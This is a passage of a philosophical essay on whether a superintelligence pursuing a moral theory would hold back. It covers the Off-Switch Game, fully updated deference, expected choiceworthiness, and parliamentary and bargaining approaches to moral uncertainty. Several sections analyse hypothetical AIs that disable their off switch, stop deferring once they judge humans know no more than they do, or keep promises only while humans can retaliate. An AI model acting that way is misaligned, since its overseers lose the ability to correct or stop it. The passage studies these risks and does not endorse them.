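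How much a superintelligence gains from being trusted depends on other people's power as well as its own abilities. In a passage that Chappell quotes, Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola argue that when utilitarians break norms for the greater good, others take burdensome precautions and the utilitarians' reputation suffers. A superintelligence would have the same reason to keep its word as long as people, or rival AIs of similar strength, could refuse to deal with it. It would gain from keeping a promise to leave Earth alone only while humans could still retaliate.

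Humans are also restrained by guilt. Hare refused to call his principles rules of thumb, because a decent person feels guilty about breaking one. If he were smuggling a refugee through the Berlin Wall in his luggage, he would feel guilty about lying to the guards even though he was certain he ought to lie, and he thought he would be a morally worse man without the guilt. Mackie and Bernard Williams doubted that an agent who knows a rule is only a means can still treat it as binding. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, principles of war and victory at the same time.

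Perhaps people can restrain themselves because their feelings arise before they finish calculating. A machine whose only final goal is a moral theory has no such feelings, and designers who added some would be giving it a second goal.

### Moderation from outside the theory

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. Holden Karnofsky, one of its funders, argued in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that the movement's central idea is dangerous if people take it too far. Maximizing something means putting everything else aside for it, he writes, and that is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have the right thing to maximize. Effective altruists are trying to maximize the good, which they can't reliably define or measure and disagree about among themselves.

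If members followed the idea without reservation, he would expect opposing factions to treat each other as enemies, since some members think the future is better the more people it contains and others think nearly the opposite. He would also expect many to lie or break promises when that seemed useful. Even if 80% of the utilitarians among them concluded that utilitarianism supports honesty, the other 20% could make the community unusually untrustworthy, and their behaviour might change what it made sense for the 80% to do.

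Karnofsky thinks effective altruists mostly avoid these problems because they are reasonable people with a broad mixture of values, who in most of their lives behave much as they would have without effective altruism. This is the part of his argument that matters most for superintelligence. If their moderation comes from values they already had, a machine given only the theory would lack that moderation.

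Several commenters replied that a correct maximizer would avoid all these results because they would be bad by the movement's own standards. One added that someone who is entirely consequentialist can still have real integrity. Karnofsky agrees that the results would probably be bad on most plausible accounts of the good, but he doubts that anyone can make the case for good behaviour compelling enough to persuade everyone. He also points out that spreading a goal can be bad for the goal. This second point is about a community of fallible people. A single machine that reasoned well would not have a careless 20%, so the commenters' reply is stronger for machines than for people, provided the machine has the right goal.

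The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, considers the case where the goal is slightly wrong. In a 2023 interview, *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, he recommends "doing most of the good that we can" instead of the most. A person who wants to improve one thing starts with the changes that achieve a lot with little sacrifice. The last changes add very little and may ruin everything else. A keen swimmer can get fit and still see her friends, but to take the final seconds off her time she may have to give up her relationships, risk injury and consider steroids.

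A made-up example shows how the last increase in effort can gain little and lose a lot. Let *x* be effort, from 0 to 1. Suppose happiness is 1 − (1 − *x*)² and freedom is 1 − *x*⁸, each as a share of its maximum. At 80% effort, happiness is at 96% and freedom is at 83%. Raising effort to 100% adds 4 percentage points of happiness but eliminates freedom.

None of this would persuade a convinced hedonist. Ord offers her a separate argument, based on what he calls moral trade. Two friends who plan to give $1,000 each to opposing charities can do better by giving the $2,000 to a charity they both value. Someone who insists on the last 1% of her own goal is a bad partner for such deals. This gives even a person with no moral doubts a reason to hold back, but only if others have something to offer her, and a superintelligence that could take what it wanted would not need to trade.

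Ord acknowledges that moderation has a drawback. Theories that clash with current moral beliefs are less likely to contain the prejudices of the time, so they have more "reformative power". If people are ignoring some group's suffering, a machine that deferred to their sense of what is reasonable might ignore it too.

Both arguments often come up in connection with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it. Bankman-Fried was willing to take the bet, with a caveat about how the worlds interact, and to keep playing. After ten rounds, the chance that anything would be left is about 0.1%. Critics infer that the same attitude led him to commit fraud. Ord says only that he may have broken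 the law to give more money away, and an answer about an imaginary bet can't establish his motive.

### A machine that asks first

One reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested that effective altruists stay safe because they are confused about what is good, which makes them hedge. The reader compared this with computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make AI safe by leaving it unsure of its goals.

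*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) turned the idea into a simple model. A robot wants to do what is best for a human, but doesn't know how good a certain act would be for her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0.

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to cover a desert with computers. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this is worth 100 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −200. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. If the human always chooses correctly, asking her first is worth 100 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, so its expected value is 80. The robot therefore gains 40 in expectation by leaving its off switch alone and letting her decide.

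Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. The result changes if she makes mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Act at once | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 68 |
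| 95% | 85 | 95 | 84.5 |
| 99% | 97 | 99 | 88.9 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 90 |

With a human who errs one time in ten, the robot stops asking when its confidence passes about 94.7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the act's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to ask = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here *r* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the act as its value rises, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² and the first term both shrink towards zero. The second term remains if she sometimes overrules the robot by mistake.

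If a self-driving car were taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch. A superintelligence might reasonably see adults the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational. Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot extremely unsure, because that makes it ineffective, and the loss of effectiveness grows with the number of options it has.

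The game also assumes that the robot's goal is the human's good as she would judge it. A hedonist machine's goal is to maximize pleasure, and people's horror at hedonium is almost no evidence of how much pleasure hedonium contains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the human's choice is unrelated to the act's value, asking is worth no more than the better of acting and switching off. If she pressed the switch at random half the time in the desert example, asking would be worth 20 and acting 40.

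### When there is nothing left to ask

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a further objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot in the game defers because the human's decision gives it information about the goal. Once it has learned all it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a version of this. In their model the off switch is the only source of information about the goal, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself.

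Even if the robot remained only 80% confident, it could conclude that people know no more about the question than it does. It would then learn nothing from someone pressing the switch, and it would act, because the expected value is 40 for acting and 0 for switching off.

A machine can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Alexander (2022) imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. Similarly, a hedonist machine might be unsure which experiences are most pleasant, and consult people about chocolate and music, without ever doubting that pleasure is all that matters.

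If the machine has learned people's values correctly, it may do no harm when it stops deferring to them. But people want an off switch mainly in case the learning has gone wrong, and a machine that had learned the wrong values could be just as confident in them. It could treat every protest as a human error, the way the superintelligence in Metzinger's thought experiment treats people's wish to go on living.

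*Ethical Injunctions* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sketched a way to make restraint last longer. An AI that knows its goals are unfinished would adopt a rule to shut down if it ever decides to deceive its programmers. It would keep the rule because such a decision would probably mean it had malfunctioned. The shutdown has to be automatic, since a malfunctioning AI that recalculated whether to shut down would probably decide against it. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't worked out the mathematics and called the idea "only a dream" for now.

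Even this rule depends on the AI believing that its goals are still unfinished. If it came to think they were complete, it would have no reason to keep the rule. Designers could make the shutdown valuable in itself, but the AI would then no longer be maximizing the moral theory alone. A pure maximizer's restraint depends on its beliefs about its own errors, other people's knowledge and their power to resist, and these beliefs are all likely to change as it becomes more capable. Years of kept promises would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do later, because an AI that still needed people's trust would have behaved the same way as one that valued promises for their own sake.

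## Maximizing expected value across several moral theories

A powerful machine that never doubts its moral theory or its own calculations has little reason to hold back. Its designers could therefore build in some doubt about the theory. They might have the machine give hedonism a credence of 10%, meaning a 10% probability of being true, and divide the other 90% among rival theories. The machine would then need a rule for choosing when the theories disagree.

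The best-known rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. The machine multiplies each theory's score for an option by its credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness of *a* = *p*₁ × *v*₁(*a*) + *p*₂ × *v*₂(*a*) + … + *p*ₙ × *v*ₙ(*a*)

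Here *p*₁ is the credence in the first theory and *v*₁(*a*) is that theory's score for option *a*. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, uses the same weighted average to rank a robot's actions.

Maximizing expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way. Even if moral truths hold necessarily, it can make sense to assign a probability to a moral theory. The thousandth digit of π is also fixed by necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

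They also imagine a woman who is certain that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt might be about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about which traits make a being a person, which is a moral one. She may not know which it is, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken.

The argument for maximizing expected choice-worthiness (MEC) covers only some moral theories. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) recommends MEC when every theory implies how much better one option is than another and these differences can be compared across theories. Absolute prohibitions are hard to fit into this method. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, it is hard to put a number on an act with a tiny risk of killing one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia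 of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out.

Where MEC does apply, it can produce sensible compromises. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty*, someone thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Suppose one option scores 0 on the first view and −100 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores −10 on both. The third has an expected score of −10 and the others −50, so MEC recommends the third, even though she is certain it is slightly wrong. Designers might hope that an uncertain superintelligence would behave like this. But MEC favors the compromise only because it gives up just a tenth of what is at stake on each view. If it gave up half on each, its expected score would be no better than the others'.

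### Dividing resources between theories

Suppose a machine has 100 units of matter and energy. It gives 10% credence to hedonism, on which turning a unit into hedonium is worth 20. It gives the other 90% to a pluralist theory, on which spending a unit on flourishing human communities is worth 2. For simplicity, hedonium has no value on the pluralist theory, and the communities have almost none on hedonism.

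Each unit of hedonium adds 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 to the expected total, and each unit of communities adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Moving a unit from communities to hedonium therefore raises the total by 0.2, and this gain is the same for every unit moved. The machine would fill the universe with hedonium and leave nothing for the communities, even though it is 90% confident that hedonium is worthless.

The same thing happens with any number of theories if each one's value is linear in resources, meaning that every extra unit adds as much as the last. If theory *i* has credence *p*ᵢ and gives a value of *k*ᵢ per unit, moving a unit from theory *j* to theory *i* changes the total by *p*ᵢ*k*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*k*ⱼ, no matter how much the machine has already moved. So, except in an exact tie, MEC gives everything to the theory with the highest product of credence and value per unit.

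The result changes if value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount. An extra unit then adds 2.0/*h* for hedonium and 1.8/*m* for communities, where *h* and *m* are the amounts already in use. The machine balances the two, which gives a split of about 53 to 47:

| Hedonium | Communities | Expected total, linear value | Expected total, logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
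| 10 | 90 | 182.0 | 12.7 |
| 53 | 47 | 190.6 | 14.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 199.8 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 200.0 | −∞ |

The machine is equally uncertain in both cases. Whether it shares depends on how value grows at very large quantities under each theory. Under the total view, it grows linearly.

### Choosing the exchange rate

The example assumed that the 20 units of value on hedonism and the 2 on the pluralist theory were on the same scale. If the designers had assigned hedonium a value of 17 instead of 20, it would have contributed only 1.7 per unit, and the communities would have received everything. An intertheoretic comparison is a rule for how much one theory's unit of value counts relative to another's.

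Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show the difficulty with two small populations:

| Population | Average wellbeing | People | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 16 | 400 |

Someone who gives half her credence to the total view and half to the average view might calculate that B is better by ½ × (400 − 200) + ½ × (25 − 50) = 87.5. But she could multiply all the average view's values by a million without changing how it ranks populations. A would then have a value of 50 million on that view and B 25 million, and A's expected value would be higher by about 12.5 million. A has the higher expected value whenever one unit on the average view counts for more than eight units on the total view.

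One solution is to use something the theories agree on to set the exchange rate between them. Making a living person better off is good on both the total view and a view that counts only people who exist now, so it seems natural to give that improvement the same value on both.

Often there are several such points of agreement, and they lead to different exchange rates between the theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years, and the prioritarian measures a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old, one prioritarian unit equals about seventeen utilitarian units.

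The relative influence of the total and average views can depend heavily on the population size at which designers assume the two agree. If they assume agreement about worlds containing one person, the total view will dominate nearly every decision in a world of billions, but if they assume it about worlds of 10^100 people, the average view will dominate instead.

Moral theories might instead already share a universal scale. There would then be many versions of the total view, differing only in how much is at stake according to each, and the machine would need a credence in every version. Greaves and Ord also discuss subjectivism, the view that any of a wide range of exchange rates between theories is rationally permissible, much as some philosophers think a wide range of starting credences is.

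van de Poel, in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, rejects MEC for decisions about imposing risks on people, partly because he thinks the theories aren't comparable. Someone making a private decision can perhaps live with an arbitrary rate. It is harder to defend one in a machine that will use it to decide what happens to everyone, since the rate matters as much as the credences and there may be no fact that makes it correct.

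### How large populations favour the total view

A theory overpowers its rivals when it determines a choice despite having low credence, because far more is at stake if it is true. This can be reasonable. People lock their bikes even when the chance of theft is under 5%. A machine that was 99.9% sure all outcomes are equally good would lose nothing by acting on the theories that make up the remaining 0.1%.

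Greaves and Ord prove that overpowering is systematic in population ethics. They consider someone who divides her credence between the total view and several rivals, including the average view, variable-value theories, and views that count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever she does. In three kinds of choice, when the population is large enough, the option with the highest expected value is the one that is best on the total view, however low her credence in that view, as long as it isn't zero.

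The simplest case is adding one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose existing people average 50 and the new person would be at 10. On the total view, adding her is worth 10 however many others there are. On the average view, adding her is bad because it lowers the average, but only by 40/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of existing people. With 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, MEC recommends adding her once *N* reaches about 400. If one unit on the average view counts as much as a million units on the total view, this threshold rises to about 400 million. A higher fixed exchange rate would raise the threshold further but not remove it.

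As populations grow, a machine that is unsure whether the total view or the average view is right moves towards the total view. This reverses the common intuition behind variable-value theories, which move from the total view towards the average view.

In another case, people can make themselves slightly better off by taking a small risk of extinction. The loss on the total view grows without limit with the possible future population, while the gain on the rival views is bounded. The same is true when people must make a sacrifice to settle other planets, because more planets make settlement better on the total view but don't increase the sacrifice. The result holds even if the sacrifice only slightly raises the chance of settlement.

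Strictly, the view that prevails under MEC is usually a critical-level view, of which the total view is the version with a critical level of zero. MEC treats several such views as one view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. For example, giving 40% credence to the total view and 10% to a view with a critical level of 12 has the same effect as giving 50% to a view with a level of 2.4. A high enough effective level could make the machine oppose a larger population.

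A rival theory can avoid being overpowered only if its opposition to population growth increases without limit as the population grows. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory outside the critical-level family meets this condition. Negative utilitarianism, which they don't discuss, seems to be an exception. If every settled planet contains some suffering, its objection to settlement grows with each planet. Combining negative utilitarianism with the total view under MEC gives an additive theory that puts extra weight on suffering and would also value resources linearly.

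These results hold in the limit, so it matters whether real populations are large enough. Greaves and Ord assume that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. In their example, present people can cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 if they give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. If a unit of wellbeing for a living person has the same value on both theories, the net gain from this sacrifice on the total view is 99 times the loss on a view that ignores future people. Maximizing expected value therefore favours the sacrifice if credence in the total view is more than about 1% of credence in the other view.

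In a hypothetical case of space settlement, 100,000 planets each support a tenth of Earth's population at half its quality of life for 200,000 years. Launching the settlements lowers present people's quality of life by 10% for a century. The future benefit is then 100 million times the present loss. The ratio would be far larger for a superintelligence that could run digital minds on most of the matter within reach.

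### Whether overpowering refutes the method

Some readers will take these results as a reason to reject MEC, a reaction Greaves and Ord call reasonable. They agree that a very small credence in the claim that it is good to set cats on fire for fun shouldn't decide anyone's actions. But tiny probabilities of vast value cause similar problems under factual uncertainty, and people still insure their houses despite those problems.

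They think their three choices are closer to insurance, for two reasons. An honest inquirer should probably give the total view and its relatives at least 1% credence, much more than the cat-burning theory deserves. The recommendations also aren't repugnant, since people already think extinction would be terrible and object at most mildly to settling space.

The second reason doesn't carry over to a maximizing superintelligence, whose options include killing everyone and turning their resources into more efficient minds. The objections to that aren't mild. Greaves and Ord are more willing to treat a recommendation as a refutation when it is repugnant. MEC implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the lives barely exceed the effective critical level, even for someone whose total credence in critical-level views is minute. Greaves and Ord suggest that this supports a limited repair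 of MEC for extreme cases. Most of a superintelligence's important choices might be extreme cases, and it isn't obvious how much of MEC would survive the repair.

### When the average view stops being a rival

The average view might also conflict with additive theories less than this discussion has assumed. Additive theories treat a world's value as a sum of separate contributions from each life. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves that many non-additive theories come to agree with additive ones when the background population, meaning the people and animals whose lives the choice doesn't affect, is large enough.

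If *Z* beings already exist at an average wellbeing of *c*, adding *n* people at wellbeing *w* raises the average by *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*). When *Z* is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *c*)/*Z*. Since *Z* is the same for every option, the average view then ranks options just as a critical-level view with a level of *c* would.

A maximizer of average wellbeing seemed earlier to favour making each mind happier over making more minds. But if 10^20 animals have already lived with an average wellbeing near zero, making eleven times as many happy minds raises the average about eleven times as much, while making each mind 20% happier raises it only 1.2 times as much. The average view would then favour filling space with people almost as strongly as the total view does.

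Variable-value theories behave the same way. Several egalitarian theories approach prioritarianism, which is also additive. Tarsney and Thomas found one exception, a theory that sharply reduces the weight of each life according to how many beings are worse off. With a large background population, it can imply that adding one excellent life does more harm than any number of even better lives could make up for, an implication they call crazy.

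One conservative estimate is that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and perhaps 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the last 500 million years. If each animal counts in proportion to its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, the mammals together still count as much as about 10^13 humans.

They then calculate how much wellbeing the present generation should give up to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population. There are 10^10 people alive at a wellbeing of 1, and there could be 10^17 more at 2. The background average is zero and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The figures give the sacrifice in average wellbeing per unit of probability, for very small changes:

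| Background population | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 million |
| 10^13 | About 4,000 | 20 million |
| 10^20 | About 20 million | 20 million |

At 20 million, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth sacrificing 2% of everyone's present wellbeing. Without the background, the average view would support a sacrifice only one ten-millionth as large.

The agreement holds only if the background population is larger than any population the machine can create. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that a civilization spread through space could support 10^52 digital lives. All the animals that have ever lived on Earth would be negligible by comparison, and the average view would go back to favouring happier minds over more of them. Only immense numbers of beings elsewhere in the universe would preserve the agreement. Tarsney and Thomas think such beings plausibly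 exist beyond our reach, but they are much less confident about this.

The welfare of distant beings would also affect which additive theory the average view resembled. If they mostly suffer, the average view's effective critical level is negative, and adding lives somewhat worse than nothing can raise the average. If they are mostly ecstatic, adding ordinary human lives lowers the average. Tarsney and Thomas note that this leaves average utilitarians open to manipulation. Total utilitarians in another galaxy could create astronomical numbers of barely happy animals and send proof of it to get average utilitarians here to act like total utilitarians.

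A defender of the average view could count only the beings that an agent can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two agents who accept the same theory and know the same facts to an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have reached.

### Ways to stop one theory taking over

When theories have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization. For each theory, the machine subtracts the mean score across all options from each option's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so that every theory's scores have the same spread. It then maximizes expected choiceworthiness (MEC) using the normalized scores. This is meant to give theories "equal say", weighted by the credence in each.

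Ted Lockhart's older proposal instead makes the gap between the best and worst options equal for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that divide almost everything into right and wrong. They compare an absolute ban on lying with a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Under Lockhart's proposal, a credence of 0.000001% in the ban would be enough to forbid lying to a murderer at the door.

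Variance normalization stops a theory from winning just because its numbers are large. In Greaves and Ord's example, A and B end up equally far apart on both views, so the choice follows the view with more credence. But normalization doesn't make the machine divide resources between theories. In the example with 100 units, value on hedonism and on the pluralist theory rises steadily with each theory's share of resources, and normalization makes the two rates equal. The machine then compares credences of 10% and 90% and gives all 100 units to the communities. With ten such theories, one with 11% credence could receive everything.

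The method also depends on how the options are listed. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories whose scores both have a variance of 54. Splitting one option into two equivalent versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. This problem can be solved by giving each option a size and dividing that size when the option is split, but someone has to choose the sizes. MacAskill and colleagues don't offer the method as a cure for overpowering, and they recommend plain MEC when theories do have a common unit.

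Under a simpler rule, "my favourite theory", the machine acts on whichever theory has the highest credence. A theory with a minute credence could then determine the machine's choices only if every other credence were smaller still. Greaves and Ord object that someone whose favourite theory has a credence of only 10% might choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another.

The rule of following the moral theory one finds most probable also depends on how a person counts theories. If she gives 60% to utilitarianism and 40% to a rival, she follows utilitarianism. If she then splits utilitarianism into two slightly different versions at 30% each, she follows the rival, although her confidence in utilitarianism hasn't changed. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two versions as one theory only if she is certain that they will never disagree in a choice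 she faces. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she could then give 1% to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2% to utilitarianism, and the rule would tell her to follow utilitarianism. For a very powerful machine, the more basic problem is that the rule would have it follow a single maximizing theory again.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes scoring an option under each theory by how much the agent would desire it if that theory were true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns it. Someone might want a galaxy of hedonium only slightly more than a planet of it, even supposing that hedonism is true. This could prevent one theory from overpowering the others, but a machine's designers would have to supply its desires. If the machine desired outcomes in proportion to their value on each theory, the same overpowering would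 occur.

Diminishing returns work better, but only if every theory with appreciable credence has them. Suppose the pluralist theory's value is logarithmic but hedonism's stays linear, with the same weights as before. The machine spends resources on communities until their weighted marginal value, 1.8/*m*, falls to hedonium's 2.0, which happens at 0.9 units. It turns the rest into hedonium. The communities get almost 1% of 100 units, but less than a millionth of a million units. The same would happen with a machine that gave 90% credence to MacAskill's Saturation View and 10% to the total view, once it had enough resources. A small preserve for humans might survive this way, but only if the pluralist theory valued it more than other uses of the same 0.9 units.

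Uncertainty about what produces value doesn't reliably lead to sharing either. Suppose a hedonist machine is 60% sure that only computer chips can feel pleasure and 40% sure that only living cells can, and suppose each would produce as much pleasure from the same resources if it could feel any. Splitting resources equally between them would guarantee half the possible pleasure. Using everything for chips would produce 60% of it in expectation, so the machine does that and accepts a 40% chance of a universe without any pleasure. A more cautious rule would favour the split. MacAskill and colleagues are open to rules that give extra weight to bad results, as long as people use the same rule for moral and factual uncertainty.

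The machine would hedge when doing so took few resources. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* treats whether two identical copies of a mind experience twice as much as one as a factual question. Suppose the machine is 90% sure that they do, and can make every mind slightly different by using 1% of its resources. Identical copies would have an expected value of about 90% of the maximum, while varied ones would have 99%. The machine would vary them, but only as much as it needed to, so the universe would still be almost uniform.

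### When uncertainty still ends in a one-sided future

A compromise can have the highest expected value under MEC even when every theory is linear, if a single use of resources does well on several of them. Suppose the machine could create lives that are worth 12 per unit on hedonism and 1.6 on the pluralist theory. Their expected value is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 2.64, which is higher than the 2.0 for hedonium. The machine would then use all its resources to create these lives. The result would be a monoculture, but it would achieve 60% of the possible value if hedonism is true and 80% if the pluralist theory is.

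Such a compromise is possible only when the expected stakes are fairly close. If hedonium were worth 2,000 per unit instead of 20, it would contribute 200 to the expected total, against 1.8 for the communities. A compromise that kept everything the pluralist theory values could sacrifice no more than about 0.9% of the pleasure. A superintelligence might well find designs for hedonium that are 100 times as efficient, or far more.

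MEC therefore still leads to a one-sided future when a theory with appreciable credence values resources linearly, has much more at stake per unit than its rivals, and allows no compromise that is nearly as good by its own standard. Doubt about that theory prevents this outcome only if the doubt is very strong. In this example, with hedonium valued at 2,000 per unit, the machine would have to be more than 99.9% sure that hedonism is false to avoid using all resources for hedonium. Designers who can't justify that much confidence would need a different way of combining theories, such as a bargaining procedure that divides resources among them.

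## Parliaments and bargains among moral theories

People who disagree about what to do usually vote or make a deal rather than average the strength of their feelings. In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom proposed that a morally uncertain person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote, and she does whatever the parliament decides.

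Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every vote, so its delegates would have no reason to bargain with the others. Bostrom therefore proposes that the delegates believe the parliament decides by lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives them a reason to bargain for even a small party's votes. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so an option with little support can't win by chance.

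Bostrom's example is someone who gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. She would mostly live selfishly, but the utilitarian delegates could give up their say over most of her life in exchange for something they care about far more, such as donations to research on preventing human extinction. Bostrom was working on the idea with Toby Ord and presented it as a metaphor that left much undetermined.

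### Voting on Kira's dinner

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) turned the sketch into something closer to a procedure. The delegates negotiate, and then each casts one vote. Newberry and Ord call the lottery rule proportional chances voting, and they keep Bostrom's trick of letting the delegates believe that the lottery will decide the outcome.

In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four theories, which send 100 delegates:

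| Theory | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrates' welfare matters too | 30 | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| All animals' welfare matters | 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Suppose that before any negotiation the 20 delegates who object only to pork split their votes evenly between the other two dishes. The pie and the linguine then have 40 votes each, and the curry has 20. Sixty delegates face a 40% chance of an outcome they think seriously wrong, and ten of them also face a 40% chance that Kira eats clams. The human-welfare delegates would lose only a little of Kira's pleasure by giving up the pie, and the vertebrate delegates would lose even less by moving from clams to curry. So the delegates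 with a lot at stake make offers to those with little, and the parliament settles on the curry, which nobody strongly opposes. Newberry and Ord think this is the most plausible result, though the example doesn't contain enough detail for a formal verdict. Kira would order the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible.

But the human-welfare delegates rank the curry last, so no deal about dinner alone could make them better off. They would need a concession on something else, such as Kira's next holiday. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to trade votes across decisions, but if dinner were the only decision, these 40 delegates would keep voting for the pie.

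A superintelligence deciding how to use the universe might be making the only decision that matters. Suppose it gives 60% credence to hedonism and 40% to the preference-satisfaction view, and that value is linear in resources on both. A delegate who believes the lottery will decide the outcome values a 60% chance of everything the same as a guaranteed 60% share, so the delegates could agree to divide the universe, but neither side would gain by it. If they vote for their favourites, hedonism gets the most votes and receives everything, which is the result the lottery was supposed to prevent.

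### Multiplying instead of adding

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what would happen if the bargainers failed to agree. The agent considers only options that are no worse than this on any of her theories, and chooses the one with the largest value of:

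(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ(*a*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ

Here *u*₁(*a*) is the first theory's score for option *a*, *d*₁ is its score for the disagreement point, and *p*₁ is the agent's credence in that theory.

For the machine with 60% credence in hedonism and 40% in the preference-satisfaction view, suppose that each theory assigns no value to the other's part of the universe, and that disagreement would leave both with nothing. If hedonism receives a share *x*, the product is *x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4. It is about 0.47 when *x* is 0.4, 0.51 when *x* is 0.6, 0.37 when *x* is 0.9, and zero when hedonism gets everything. The product is largest where 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.6, so each theory gets a share equal to its credence.

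MEC adds up scores, so it would have given everything to one theory. Maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of each theory's gains, so every theory's gains have diminishing returns in the calculation, even if the theory itself is linear. The result also doesn't depend on the scale of a theory's scores. Multiplying all of hedonism's scores by a million multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the same option wins. In the earlier example, where hedonism had 10% credence and a pluralist theory 90%, the machine would turn 10 of its 100 units into hedonium, whether hedonium was worth 20 per unit or 20 million.

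This solves the problem of overpowering, but it may not produce a future that many people would like. With a 60/40 split, three-fifths of the galaxies might become hedonium while the rest filled up with minds whose preferences are easy to satisfy. That would make two monocultures, and ten linear theories would make ten. The division does limit the damage from a mistaken theory. If hedonism is false, 60% of the universe is wasted instead of all of it. But each theory is still pursued without limit inside its own territory, and a varied human world would exist only if some theory with enough credence valued one.

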